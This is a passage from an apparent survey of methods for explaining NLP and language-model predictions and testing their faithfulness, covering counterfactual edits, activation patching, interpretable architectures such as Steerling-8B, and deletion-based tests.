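The first simplification can make the scores more faithful. Suppose half of all reviews contain both "great" and "love" and half contain neither, and a model outputs 1 whenever "great" is present and ignores "love". With no words known, its expected output is 0.5. Under the original definition, knowing that "love" is present raises this to 1, because "great" always comes with it. Both words get a Shapley value of 0.25. If we instead fill in unknown words without regard to the rest of the review, "great" gets 0.5 and "love" gets 0.

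SHAP's definition can give credit to a word the model never uses, just because it tends to appear with one the model does use. The simplification avoids this, but it runs the model on combinations of words that nobody would write.

Lyu and colleagues add that the theoretical guarantees apply to exact Shapley values, and that no one has tested empirically whether they still hold under SHAP's approximations. Lundberg and Lee's user studies found that SHAP agrees better with human intuition than some alternatives, but this is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

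For the small function, the input methods give the following results, with a missing word set to 0:

| Method | Result for the film review |
|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 for each word |
| Smallest set that flips the output | "great" and "love" together |
| Smallest set that preserves the output | "great" alone, or "love" alone |
| Linear fit, equal weights | 0.5 for each word |
| Shapley values | 0.5 for each word |

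All of these correctly describe the same function. I would choose the two sets over the scores here, because they show that either word was enough and neither was necessary. Scores of 0.5 each would also fit a function that added half a point for each word.

### Replacing text instead of deleting it

Deleting "great" leaves "This movie is. I love it.", which is unlike most reviews in the training data. If the prediction changes, the cause may be the missing word or the broken sentence. Replacing "great" with "OK" avoids the broken sentence, but the score then measures the effect of "great" compared with "OK". Comparing it with "terrible" would probably give a larger score.

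An edited text of this kind is called a *counterfactual example*. According to Lyu and colleagues, a good one has to fit the intended new label, make sense as a text, and differ from the original only in the intended feature. The last requirement is hard to meet when the feature is a concept spread over a whole text, such as the quality of the service in a restaurant review. People can write these edits well, but paying them is expensive.

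Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*, had a language model write them. One of their examples is the review "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter." To measure the effect of service, the language model changes it to "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter." The estimated effect for this review is

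f(edited review) − f(original review)

where f is the sentiment model's prediction. To get the effect across a whole dataset, Gat and colleagues average over many reviews.

The prompt also tells the language model which other concepts to keep fixed. This matters because restaurants with good service often have good food too, so if we compared reviews that praise the service with reviews that criticise it, some of the difference would come from the food. An edit that drops the decor from the example, leaving "Excellent lobster and rude waiter", measures the effect of the decor instead. Researchers need a causal graph, a diagram of which concepts they believe affect which others, to decide what to keep fixed, and a wrong graph can lead to wrong edits.

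Gat and colleagues tested this on restaurant reviews for which people had already written edited versions. They compared the effects estimated from each method's texts with those estimated from the human edits, for 24 kinds of change and five sentiment models. They also tested *matching*, which searches existing reviews for a similar one with the new value of the concept. The table gives the average error when each method uses one text or ten.

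| Method | One text | Ten texts |
|---|---|---|
| Small model trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT, three examples in the prompt | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| ChatGPT, no examples | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Gat and colleagues' matching method | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Random match | 0.66 | 0.54 |

The written edits were clearly better than matches, although matching can be up to 1,000 times faster. The small model did best, but it must be trained on human edits.

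Gat and colleagues also prove that counterfactual methods are *order-faithful*, meaning that if a method ranks one concept's effect above another's, the true effect is also larger. They show that methods based only on observed data can lack this property. The proof requires the edited texts to give the same predictions, on average, as true counterfactuals would. A language model's edits may not meet this condition. For example, the model may make a whole review more enthusiastic when asked only to make its comments about the service more positive. The theorem supports the approach, but each set of edits still needs checking.

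Gat and colleagues then built a new benchmark for a different task, identifying a speaker's position on a topic such as climate change, and had GPT-4 write the reference edits. The results followed a similar pattern. Using a language model this way makes benchmarks much easier to build, but if language models write both the reference edits and the edits under test, both sets may contain the same mistakes.

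### Explaining a model from its text output

LIME needs a number from the model for each altered input, but many commercial language models return only text. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) proposes ESCI for such models, a method that works with whole sentences and trains two networks.

The first is a surrogate, a stand-in for the language model. It learns from the model's prompts and responses to give a low score, called *energy*, to parts that belong together and a high score to mismatched ones. The second network, the interpreter, takes a prompt and one sentence of the response and selects the prompt sentences that influenced it. Its training minimises

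E(selected, target) − E(unselected, target) + λ · (size of the selection)

E is the energy, and the target is the response sentence to explain. The selected sentences should fit the target well, the rest should fit it badly, and the selection should be small.

Rezaee and colleagues tested the explanations on biographies that language models wrote from lists of facts. They ran each model again with only the facts the explanation selected, then with only the others, and measured how strongly each new text still implied the target sentence. The two results should differ greatly if the explanation selected the right facts. They compared ESCI with a version of LIME that scores changes in the text.

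| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| ESCI | 0.108 | 0.228 |
| Text-only LIME | 0.131 | 0.250 |
| Random selection | −0.244 | −0.283 |

LIME was slightly better here, and much better when the measure was similarity to the target sentence (with Llama, 0.301 against 0.023). Rezaee and colleagues attribute the similarity result to overlap in wording. ESCI needs fewer queries in total once there are more than 20 prompts, because it used 20,000 for training and none after that, while LIME used 1,000 for every prompt.

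Rezaee and colleagues describe their method as observational attribution, not causal modelling. Once trained, the interpreter explains a response without anyone changing the prompt that produced it, which saves work but weakens the evidence. A prompt sentence might get a high score because similar sentences usually appear with similar responses, even if this particular response didn't depend on it. For a single important response, the slower method seems better.

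### Changing values inside the model

Changing the text shows only how the output depends on the text, so it can't distinguish the network for min(1, x1 + x2) from the program that stops after finding "great". We can distinguish them by changing something inside the computation. If we force the network's hidden unit to 1, the output for the film review drops from 1 to 0. If we damage the line of the program that adds x1 and x2, the output stays at 1, because the program never reaches that line.

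The simplest internal intervention is to set a unit to zero. Li and colleagues did this in networks that label words with grammatical and other properties. In later layers, importance was spread more evenly over the units, so removing any single one did less harm.

Li and colleagues also erased individual numbers from the input word vectors. In GloVe, a popular set of word vectors, a single number dominated almost every task, and its size was related to how common the word was. When they removed it and retrained the network, another number became dominant. When they removed both and retrained, performance didn't drop. The original network relied on the first number even though the task didn't require it, so an explanation of that network's predictions should mention it.

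But zero isn't always a neutral value. The hidden unit in the small network is already at 0 for the film review, so setting it to zero doesn't change the prediction, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the unit is irrelevant.

#### Causal mediation analysis

*Causal mediation analysis* treats a neuron as a *mediator*, something through which the input affects the output. It replaces the neuron's value with the value it has on another input, instead of an arbitrary zero. Vig and colleagues used it in 2020 to study gender bias in the language model GPT-2.

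After the prompt "The nurse said that", a biased model may be much more likely to write "she" than "he". If the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she" is 0.2, and changing "nurse" to "man" raises this ratio to 4, the *total effect* of the change is a twentyfold increase. We then go back to "nurse" but give one neuron the value it had for "man". If the ratio rises only to 0.4, the *indirect effect* through this neuron is a doubling. We measure the *direct effect* by changing the word to "man" while holding the neuron at its value for "nurse".

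Vig and colleagues found that the bias was concentrated in a relatively small proportion of GPT-2's neurons, especially in the middle layers. Lyu and colleagues note that this study and several successors changed one neuron at a time, so they could miss neurons that work together. A later method searches for small groups of neurons. The study of that method is the only one of the four Lyu and colleagues discuss that reports an empirical test of faithfulness.

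#### Activation patching

*Activation patching* uses the same idea to find out where in a network the information behind a prediction is. It requires two inputs with different outputs, and usually the same number of tokens so that their positions line up:

1. **Clean run.** Run the model on "This movie is great. I love it." and save all its activations.
2. **Corrupted run.** Run it on "This movie is dull. I hate it."
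3. **Patched run.** Run the corrupted review again, but replace the activation at one position in one layer with the saved one from the clean run. Let the model compute everything after that as usual.
4. **Recovered effect.** Measure how far the output has moved back towards the clean result.

The recovered effect is

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the output is the model's score for "positive" minus its score for "negative", and it is 4 in the clean run and −2 in the corrupted run. With invented numbers, the patched runs might look like this:

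| Restored activation | Patched output | Recovered effect |
|---|---|---|
| "movie", layer 3 | −1.9 | 0.02 |
| "great", layer 3 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| "love", layer 3 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| Marker token, layer 11 | 3.7 | 0.95 |

In this example, most of the information that determines the label is still at the positions of "great" and "love" in layer 3. By layer 11, nearly all of it has reached the marker token, from which the model computes the label. Patching shows that the information at each point can change the prediction, while an attention heat map might only suggest the same route. Swapping "spider" for "ant" inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 was a closely related intervention.

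The direction of the patch determines what it tests. Restoring a value in the corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient there, while corrupting it in the clean run tests whether it is necessary there. In the small function, if the corrupted review contains neither word, restoring "great" or "love" alone takes the output from 0 to 1, a recovered effect of 100%. Putting the corrupted value of one word into the clean run doesn't change the output, so a researcher who ran only this second test would miss both words.

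### Removing or reversing a concept

Probing can't show whether a model uses a property that it encodes. One way to find out is to remove the property from the representation and see whether the prediction changes.

*Iterative null-space projection* does this with linear algebra. First, train a linear classifier to read the property from the representations. This classifier has a direction, w, along which the two values of the property differ. Then remove the part of each representation x that lies along w. If w has length 1, the new representation is

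x′ = x − (w · x) w

For example, if x is (2, 1) and the classifier's direction w is (0.6, 0.8), then w · x is 2 and x′ is (0.8, −0.6), so w · x′ is 0. A new classifier may still find the property along another direction, so the procedure repeats until no linear classifier can.

*Amnesic Probing* (2021) used this method to test whether language models rely on properties such as parts of speech. *CausalLM*, from about the same time, instead trains the model against an opponent that tries to recover the concept. In both cases, a larger change in the prediction is stronger evidence that the original model used the concept.

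Lyu and colleagues cite work showing that both approaches can leave some of the concept behind and can damage other information that the task needs. A prediction may therefore change because of the damage, or stay the same because the model is using what remains of the concept. They also raise the more basic objection that syntax is so fundamental to language that a model without any knowledge of it may hardly count as a language model, and its behaviour might then reveal little about the original.

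*AlterRep*, which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2021, reverses a property instead of removing it. They tested whether models use sentence structure to choose between "is" and "are" in

The man that they see ___ here.

The correct word is "is", because the subject is "man". But "they", which is closer to the gap, would need "are". To get the answer right from the structure, a model has to represent that the gap is outside the clause "that they see".

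Ravfogel and colleagues first trained a probe to read this from the representation of the gap. They then used projections to flip it, so that the representation placed the gap inside the clause. In the simplest version of such a flip, we subtract the component along w twice:

x″ = x − 2 (w · x) w

With the numbers above, x″ is (−0.4, −2.2), and w · x″ is −2 instead of 2. The property has the same strength but the opposite sign.

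After the change, the probability of "are" relative to "is" rose significantly, as we would expect if the model now connected the verb with "they". This is good evidence that the model uses the clause boundary to choose the verb, because general damage to the representation would be less likely to produce that particular error. Another study from 2021 got similar results with sentences that have two possible structures, such as "I saw the boy and the girl ___ tall", where both "is" and "are" can be correct.

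### The cost of running the model again

For the nine tokens of the film review, leave-one-out needs ten forward passes, including one for the original, while a gradient needs one forward and one backward pass. Exact Shapley values need 512 forward passes. Patching each position at each layer of a twelve-layer model, one at a time, takes 120 runs if we include the marker token, plus the clean and corrupted runs. In their experiments with LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues used 15,000 altered inputs per explanation. They needed about ten minutes to explain a large network's prediction for a single image, but could explain a prediction by 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds with 5,000 samples.

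Faster computers help with this, but researchers still have to choose what replaces the thing they remove. In a text, the replacement could be nothing, a neutral word or a word with the opposite meaning. Inside the model, it could be zero, an average or a value from another run. Gat and colleagues warn that careless interventions produce implausible inputs or internal states, and the model's response to these may have little to do with how it handled the original review. Critics of deletion have used this weakness to build biased models whose biases LIME and SHAP fail to detect. A score for "great" therefore needs to be reported along with what replaced the word.

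## Self-explanatory models: explanations built into the prediction

A self-explanatory model produces its explanation as a step in computing its prediction, whereas most methods in the other four families take a finished model and estimate what led to its prediction. For example, a model might select "great" and "love" from the film review, then compute "positive" from those two words alone. Because the label was computed from those words, nobody has to choose a baseline, a neighbourhood or a replacement word to estimate what it depended on.

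Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued for using self-explanatory models in areas like healthcare and criminal justice. She argued that trying to explain black boxes is likely to perpetuate bad practices and could do catastrophic harm. One reason to agree is that an explanation that matched a black box on every input could replace it. Any other explanation is wrong about some people, and a defendant can't know whether he is one of them.

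Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, add that ordinary training rewards only good predictions. It doesn't require a model's representations to divide into meaningful units, or its response to a missing word to be informative, so post-hoc methods look for structure that may not exist. Two models with the same accuracy can also give contradictory explanations for the same input, so even a faithful post-hoc explanation depends on which model training happened to produce.

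*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* gives a test for whether a design has this advantage. The model must compute its output through the interpretable parts, so that changing them directly changes the output.

### Architectures that a person can follow

The generalised additive model, which Hastie and Tibshirani proposed in 1986, passes this test easily. It computes

F(x) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

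Each fᵢ is a learned curve for one feature, so a reader can plot it and see exactly what that feature contributes. But no such model can compute min(1, x1 + x2), because if "great" and "love" each raise the output from 0 to 1 on their own, the two together must raise it to 2. The best additive fit to the four combinations of words gives the film review 1.25, just as LIME's equally weighted fit did. Because 1.25 is now the model's own output rather than a poor approximation of another model's, the explanation is exact, but the prediction is 0.25 too high.

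Later versions add a term for each pair of features. With whole words as features, x1 + x2 − x1x2 is always right, and it explains the film review as 1 for "great", 1 for "love" and −1 for having both. This quickly becomes unwieldy, since a 120-word review has 7,140 pairs.

Self-explaining neural networks, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola introduced in 2018, keep the sum but let a network choose new coefficients for every input:

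f(x) = Σᵢ θᵢ(x) · hᵢ(x)

Here the hᵢ are concepts and the θᵢ are their coefficients. If the concepts are the two words and both coefficients are 1/max(1, x1 + x2), the sum equals min(1, x1 + x2) for every input. The film review gets coefficients of 0.5 and 0.5, though coefficients of 1 and 0 would produce the same output for this review. The design narrows the choice by requiring the coefficients to be stable, but the network that computes them is still opaque.

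#### Module networks

*Neural module networks* turn a question into a program whose steps are small networks. Lyu and colleagues use the question "Are there more donuts than bagels in the image?", which becomes

compare(count(donuts), count(bagels))

If the image shows five donuts and three bagels, the two count modules should output 5 and 3, and the compare module should output "yes". When the answer is wrong, a reader can check whether the counting or the comparison failed.

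The earliest version, from 2016, learned only the modules and relied on ready-made tools to parse the question and lay out the program. Later versions also learned the layout, and then the parser. Most of the evidence that they work comes from questions about synthetic images. In 2020, Gupta and colleagues added modules for operations such as counting and finding the largest number, so a network could answer questions about real text, like who kicked the longest field goal in the second quarter of a match. The question "Which quarterback threw the most touchdown passes?" remained difficult because it requires a separate count for each player, and no obvious module does that.

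The program fixes the order of the steps but not what each module computes. Developers usually train the modules using only the final answer, so the module named "count" may not learn to count. Supervising the intermediate outputs makes the modules more faithful but lowers accuracy on the task. Developers can also train each module separately on synthetic examples and then freeze it.

#### Prototypes

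A prototype network makes its predictions by comparing the input with typical cases. It learns a small set of vectors, called *prototypes*, along with the rest of its weights. To classify a review, it measures how similar the review's representation is to each prototype and computes the label from those similarities alone. People can't read a vector, so developers can show the training text closest to each prototype instead.

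For example, the film review might have a similarity of 0.9 to a prototype shown as "The movie is awesome" and 0.2 to one shown as "What a dull film". With weights of 2 and −2, the score for "positive" is 1.8 − 0.4 = 1.4. These similarities determine the label, whereas ordinary nearest neighbours only suggest how a network treats a review. But the similarities don't show which words made the review similar to the prototype. PRISM, a 2026 system that Madsen and colleagues mention, uses a learned prototype layer to trace outputs to training data.

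#### Concept bottlenecks

Koh and colleagues introduced the *concept bottleneck model* in 2020. One part of the network predicts concepts that people have named in advance, and another part computes the label from those predictions alone. Training therefore needs the correct concept values for each example as well as the correct label.

For the review "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter," the network might give food 0.9, decor 0.8 and service 0.1, then compute the rating as 2 × food + decor + 2 × service, which is 2.8. Someone who thinks service deserves 0.9 can change that value and see from the formula that the rating rises by exactly 1.6, without computing a gradient or altering the review.

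The bottleneck discards anything that isn't on the list of concepts. If the diner also complained about the noise and "noise" isn't a concept, the rating can't reflect it. Some designs therefore add a side channel that carries other information past the concepts. CB-LLM, a 2025 version for language models, trains this channel adversarially so that it won't duplicate the named concepts. But the concepts explain less of the prediction as it relies more on the side channel.

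The names can also be incomplete. When both parts train together, the value for "service" may also encode other information that helps predict the rating, a problem known as *concept leakage*. Changing the value would still change the prediction by the calculated amount, but that change would not be due to service alone.

### Does the prediction depend on the explanation?

Other self-explanatory models produce an explicit explanation, usually an extract from the input or a text in ordinary language. The network may be as opaque as any other, so the guarantee of faithfulness depends on what the *predictor*, the part that makes the prediction, receives as input.

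| Order | What the predictor sees | Arrow from explanation to prediction | What this guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict-then-explain | The input | None | Nothing |
| Explain-then-predict | The explanation | The only route | The predictor used nothing else |
| Joint prediction and explanation | Usually both | Possible but not required | Nothing |

In *predict-then-explain* models, the prediction is already fixed when the model produces the explanation. Lyu and colleagues point out that these models therefore have the same weakness as post-hoc methods. They may even be worse, because developers train the explainer to imitate human explanations, which rewards plausible explanations.

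#### Rationale models

*Explain-then-predict* models address this by withholding the input from the predictor. In a rationale model, an extractor selects a few words and the predictor receives only those. If the extractor selects only "great", the predictor must predict "positive" from that word alone.

Learning to select words is hard because keeping or dropping a word is an all-or-nothing choice with no useful gradient, and there are too many possible selections to try them all. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) used reinforcement learning, which tries out selections and rewards the good ones. Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019) reformulated the choice so that ordinary gradient training works. Jain and colleagues (2020) avoided the search by selecting words with a post-hoc method, such as gradient scores.

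Jain and colleagues' version keeps the guarantee of faithfulness even if its post-hoc gradient scores misrepresent the model they came from. Suppose the scores pick "movie" instead of "great". The new predictor receives only "movie", so it must base its label on that word. The rationale is therefore faithful to the new predictor, but whether it is faithful to the original model remains an open question.

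The guarantee also applies only to the predictor. The extractor reads the whole review, so "love" may have influenced which words it kept. Knowing that the predictor used "great" also doesn't explain how it used the word. And some tasks don't suit short extracts. A few words may be enough to judge sentiment, but deciding whether one sentence implies another usually requires most of both.

For such tasks, the explanation can be free text. Given one sentence about an adult holding a stick and another about an adult walking away empty-handed, the explainer might write that holding a stick means using one's hands. The predictor then has to label the pair "contradiction" from that explanation alone. However, the wording may reveal the label, since explanations of the form "X is a type of Y" usually accompany "entailment". Kumar and Talukdar's NILE (2020) therefore writes an explanation for each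 of the three possible labels and has the predictor compare them. This removes the clue, because every pair comes with an explanation in each style.

#### Joint prediction

If a predictor receives both the input and the explanation, its prediction may not depend on the explanation. The same is true when a single model generates the explanation and the prediction as one text. Dividing the work into steps can make the prediction depend on the explanation. ProofWriter (2021) determines whether a statement follows from a set of premises. One version generates a whole proof at once, and nothing ensures that its answer depends on that proof. The other derives one conclusion at a time and uses each conclusion as a premise for later steps. Lyu and colleagues consider this version faithful by construction, though it is slower and limited to shorter inputs.

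### Chain of thought and programs

*Chain of thought* is the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer. It belongs in this family because the model produces it as part of making the prediction, without a separate explanation method. A language model generates each token from all the text before it, so the answer can depend on the reasoning. But that text also includes the question, so the model can answer from the question directly without using the reasoning. Experiments are needed to determine whether a particular answer depended on the reasoning.

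Some variants weaken the connection further. Self-consistency, for example, samples several chains of thought and chooses the most common answer, so no single chain explains the final answer.

In *program-based* variants, the language model writes code and an ordinary interpreter runs it. Program-of-Thought and PAL, both from 2022, use Python. Asked how many seats are free in a cinema that has 12 rows of 15 seats with 37 taken, the model might write:

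- seats = 12 * 15
- free = seats - 37

The interpreter outputs 143. If the model had written 12 * 16, the output would have been 155, because the interpreter has no access to the question and can't correct the mistake. The code therefore faithfully explains how the answer came about. These methods also beat ordinary chain of thought by a large margin on many arithmetic and symbolic tasks.

Faithful CoT (Lyu et al., 2023) alternates code with plain-language comments to help users follow it. The interpreter skips the comments, so its guarantee of faithfulness doesn't cover them.

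How the model came to write the program remains opaque, which matters more for some tasks than others. In the cinema problem, most of the reasoning is in the code, but for the film review, a model could write a program with the single line `label = "positive"`. The interpreter would execute it faithfully, but the model would have made the whole decision while writing that line.

### How far interpretable language models have scaled

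In April 2026, *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* found that researchers had tested most inherently interpretable architectures only at small or moderate scale. The largest test since then is Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that Madsen and colleagues trained on about 1.35 trillion tokens and described in August 2026.

Steerling is a *diffusion language model*. It learns by filling in tokens that training has hidden behind a mask, and it generates text in blocks of 64 tokens. Between the transformer and the final layer, Madsen and colleagues inserted a concept module, which splits the transformer's vector h into three parts:

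h = k + u + ε

The first part, k, is a weighted sum of directions for 33,732 named concepts, which an automated system had already labelled in the training text. The second part, u, is a similar sum for about three times as many concepts that the model learned without names. The residual, ε, is whatever remains. Because the final layer is linear, the score of every possible output token splits into the same three parts. With invented numbers, a score of 6 for "excellent" might consist of 2 from a "praise" concept, 1.5 from "film criticism", 2 from unnamed concepts and 0.5 from the residual.

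The evidence for faithfulness comes from training, which pushed the model to predict through the concepts, partly by randomly removing some of the residual. The parts also add up exactly, but that alone is not evidence of faithfulness. The residual is defined as whatever the concepts leave over, so the sum would be exact even if the concepts were useless, just as a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction and error add up exactly to its input.

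This pressure largely worked. On average, concepts account for 87.6% of the total size of the contributions to a token's score. But that figure includes concepts nobody has named, so it overstates how much of a prediction a person could understand. Madsen and colleagues also tried smaller models without the residual and found that they lost too much capability.

#### Agreement and validity

Madsen and colleagues define faithfulness by two conditions:

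- **Agreement.** The explanation predicts what an intervention will do to the output. If Δ is the actual change and Δ̂ is the change that the explanation implies, then |Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ, where ξ is a chosen tolerance.
- **Validity.** Training has prepared the model for the kind of intervention in question, so its response isn't just a reaction to something unfamiliar.

This is more precise than "what led the model to its prediction", but whether an explanation counts as faithful depends on which interventions are included. For min(1, x1 + x2), removing either word from the film review changes the output by 0, and removing both lowers it by 1. Scores of 0 and 0 are correct for each single removal but off by 1 for the double removal. Scores of 0.5 and 0.5 are correct for the double removal but off by 0.5 for each single one. No pair of additive scores is correct for all three.

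Steerling avoids this problem for its concepts because the final layer is linear. Removing "praise" from the sum while holding everything else fixed lowers the score for "excellent" by exactly 2. Agreement is perfect only for changes made at that point. The definition doesn't require anyone to understand how the transformer arrived at the concepts, and Madsen and colleagues don't claim that the whole model is understandable.

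Validity required an extra phase of training. After the main training run, Madsen and colleagues tried to steer the text towards chosen concepts by adding the concepts' directions in earlier layers, but about a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the directions were added. They concluded that this happened because the model had never been trained with such changes, so they included some in the extra phase. The average score for how clearly the target concept appeared in the text then rose from 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2.

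Steerling uses integrated gradients for input tokens, with the mask as the baseline. The mask is a better baseline than all-zero vectors because it appears many times in training. But the points along the path are blends of a mask and a word, which don't occur in training on masked text, so the claim that the whole path consists of familiar states seems too strong.

#### The cost in performance

Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six other open models of similar size averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%. Those models were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power and on different data, so the comparison can't isolate how much interpretability reduces performance. Madsen and colleagues tested this directly by training smaller models with and without the concept module, over a thousandfold range of computing power. They conclude that the module reduces performance by a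 small amount that doesn't grow with scale.

That conclusion is encouraging but not secure. The module makes up about 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model but only 4% in Steerling, which puts the smallest interpretable models at an unusual disadvantage. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that this probably makes the improvement with scale look faster than it is. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same data without the module would be a better test.

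#### Sparse weights

Another approach makes the network itself simpler, without using named concepts. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models in which most weights are zero, so each unit connects to few others. For several simple tasks, they removed as much of the network as they could while preserving performance. The remaining *circuits* were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models with a similar training loss. Deleting only the circuit from the full network severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary for the tasks as well as sufficient.

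*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends this to single weights. In sparse models, including one for computer code, a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights had individual explanations, far more than in dense models. These networks don't output explanations, so researchers still have to find and describe the circuits, although the models make that much easier.

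Sparse models are also inefficient on current hardware and hard to scale. Gao and colleagues therefore trained some of them alongside an existing dense model, using linear maps called bridges to convert each model's representations into the other's. Researchers could then use a sparse model to interpret a dense model already in use. But the explanation would again come from a second model, and how faithful that explanation is to the dense model would depend on how well the bridges work.

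## How the faithfulness of an explanation is tested

Researchers cannot test an explanation by comparing it with the model's true reasons, because nobody knows those reasons. They can record every activation in a network, but they cannot directly compare those numbers with the words "great" and "love". Sun notes that they therefore rely on indirect tests, which make different assumptions and may measure different things.

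Jacovi and Goldberg set two limits on tests of faithfulness. The first is that human approval must not count as evidence of faithfulness. People who judge an explanation don't know what the model did, so their approval measures only plausibility. This rules out comparing explanations with words that people have marked as relevant. The second is that tests must not use the correct labels, because a method should explain a model's mistakes as well as its successes. If a model calls a positive film review negative, the test should concern what led the model to "negative" rather than the evidence for "positive".

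### Three assumptions behind the tests

According to Jacovi and Goldberg, the existing tests rest on three assumptions, which they set out without defending:

- *The model assumption.* Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.
- *The prediction assumption.* A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
- *The linearity assumption.* Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently of the rest.

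The function min(1, x1 + x2), where x1 stands for "great" and x2 for "love", can break all three. The network that adds the two inputs and the program that stops after finding "great" compute the same outputs in different ways. If "great" is changed to "good" in the film review, the program still outputs 1, but now it has to read "love" first. How much "great" adds to the output depends on whether "love" is present.

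Because real models break these assumptions too, critics can nearly always find a case in which a method fails. Jacovi and Goldberg call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn", so they prefer to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. They leave open how to define those degrees formally.

### Predicting the model from its explanation

*Simulatability* is how well an observer who has the explanation can predict what the model will do. Researchers usually measure the observer's accuracy on new inputs with and without explanations, and take the difference. The observer has to predict the model's decision even when that decision is wrong.

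The observer can be a fixed rule, a second model or a person. In 2021, Ye, Nair and Durrett used a rule that adds up the importance scores of some features and compares the total with a threshold. Lyu and colleagues consider this the most rigorous version, because the rule adds no outside knowledge. But the result depends on the threshold. Suppose an explanation of the small function gives "great" and "love" 0.5 each. With a threshold of 0.4, the rule predicts the output correctly for all four combinations of words, but with a threshold of 0.6 it gets both one-word reviews wrong. Good test inputs are also hard to produce in large numbers. People can write only so many, and programs that generate them from logical rules work only for some tasks.

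If the observer is a second model, it can learn to infer the label directly from the explanation, a problem called *label leakage*. In natural language inference, an explanation that contains "not" very often goes with the label "contradiction", so the observer can predict the label without learning anything about the first model's reasons. In the extreme case, an explanation that only states the label gets a perfect score. A second model can also use cues that people wouldn't notice, such as a punctuation mark. And if it can learn the task by itself, even a good explanation will barely improve its predictions.

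Researchers can filter out the visible cues when the observers are human. But when people fail to predict the model's answer, the explanation may be unfaithful or just hard to understand. People also tend to give the answer they think is right instead of the one the model would give.

Lyu and colleagues describe three corrections for leakage:

- *Leakage-adjusted simulatability* (LAS), from 2020, separates the explanations that leak the label from those that don't, and gives both groups equal weight. Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak and raise the observer's accuracy by 40 percentage points, and the other 10 don't raise it at all. The ordinary gain is 36 points, but the adjusted gain is 20. If every explanation leaks, there is only one group and the correction does nothing.
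- Pruthi and colleagues (2022) show the observer explanations during training only. It then has to predict the model's decisions on new inputs without them.
- REV, also from 2022, measures what an explanation adds to the input and the label. If a model answers "enjoy nature" when asked why people go hiking, the explanation "people go hiking to enjoy nature" scores badly. One that says hiking means going for long walks in the country scores better.

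Leakage isn't always a fault, since it is hard to explain a contradiction without using some kind of negation.

Even without leakage, a correct prediction shows only that the explanation matches the model's behaviour. The rule "positive if either word is present" predicts the output of the adding network and the program that stops early equally well, but it doesn't show that the program never read "love".

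### Stability under small changes

Another test makes a small change to the input and checks whether the explanation stays about the same. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's early version, from 2018, required similar inputs to have similar explanations. But a small change to the input may change the model's output a lot, and then the explanation should change too. Later versions therefore count only cases in which the output stays about the same.

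This works better for images than for text, which can't be changed imperceptibly. Even words with similar meanings may have quite different representations in the model. Adding a little noise to a word's vector avoids that problem, but the result may not correspond to any word.

The prediction assumption is a bigger problem. Lyu and colleagues imagine two photographs of cats that differ only in fur length. A model could recognise one cat by its body and the other by its ears, so faithful explanations of the two predictions would differ. In 2022, Ju and colleagues found that rationale models sometimes gave similar texts the same label for different reasons. An explanation that changes between similar inputs may therefore accurately describe a model whose reasoning also changes. Stability makes explanations easier to follow, but it's poor evidence of faithfulness.

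### Deleting the important words

Deletion tests remove the words that an explanation ranks highest and measure the effect on the prediction. The two standard measures come from ERASER, a benchmark that DeYoung and colleagues published in 2020. *Comprehensiveness* is the drop in the model's confidence after removing the top words, and *sufficiency* is the drop after keeping only those words.

For example, suppose an explanation of the film review picks out "great" and "love". The model gives "positive" a probability of 0.95 for the full review, 0.40 without the two words, and 0.90 for the two words alone:

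- Comprehensiveness: 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55
- Sufficiency: 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05

A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and a sufficiency score close to zero, so this one does well on both. The scores depend on how many words count as "top" words, so some researchers average the drop over several cut-offs. This average is called the *area over the perturbation curve* (AOPC).

Both measures can go wrong when words overlap in what they contribute. For the program that stops after finding "great", the faithful explanation of its output on the film review is "great" alone. If we delete "great", the program finds "love" instead and still outputs 1, so comprehensiveness is 0, the score of a useless explanation. Adding "love" to the explanation raises comprehensiveness to 1, even though the program never read "love" in the original review.

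Sufficiency has a related problem, which De Cao and colleagues pointed out in 2020. Suppose a model has to find the answer to a question in a paragraph. If we hide everything except the answer, the model will choose it, even if it used the rest of the paragraph when nothing was hidden.

Deletion tests also produce strange inputs, as leave-one-out does. This problem is worse in text than in images, where a missing pixel barely changes the meaning. Yin and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid it by shifting each word's vector by the same small amount instead of deleting the word. But some words have many close neighbours in the vector space and others have few, so a shift of the same size can produce something familiar for one word and something meaningless for another.

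#### The circularity objection

Lyu and colleagues consider it a more fundamental problem that measuring the effect of removing words is itself an explanation method, from the counterfactual family. A deletion test therefore uses one explanation method as the standard for all the others. If the test removes a single word, the best possible explanation picks the word that leave-one-out would rank first. Ju and colleagues showed that AOPC reduces to leave-one-out in this way when the number of features is restricted.

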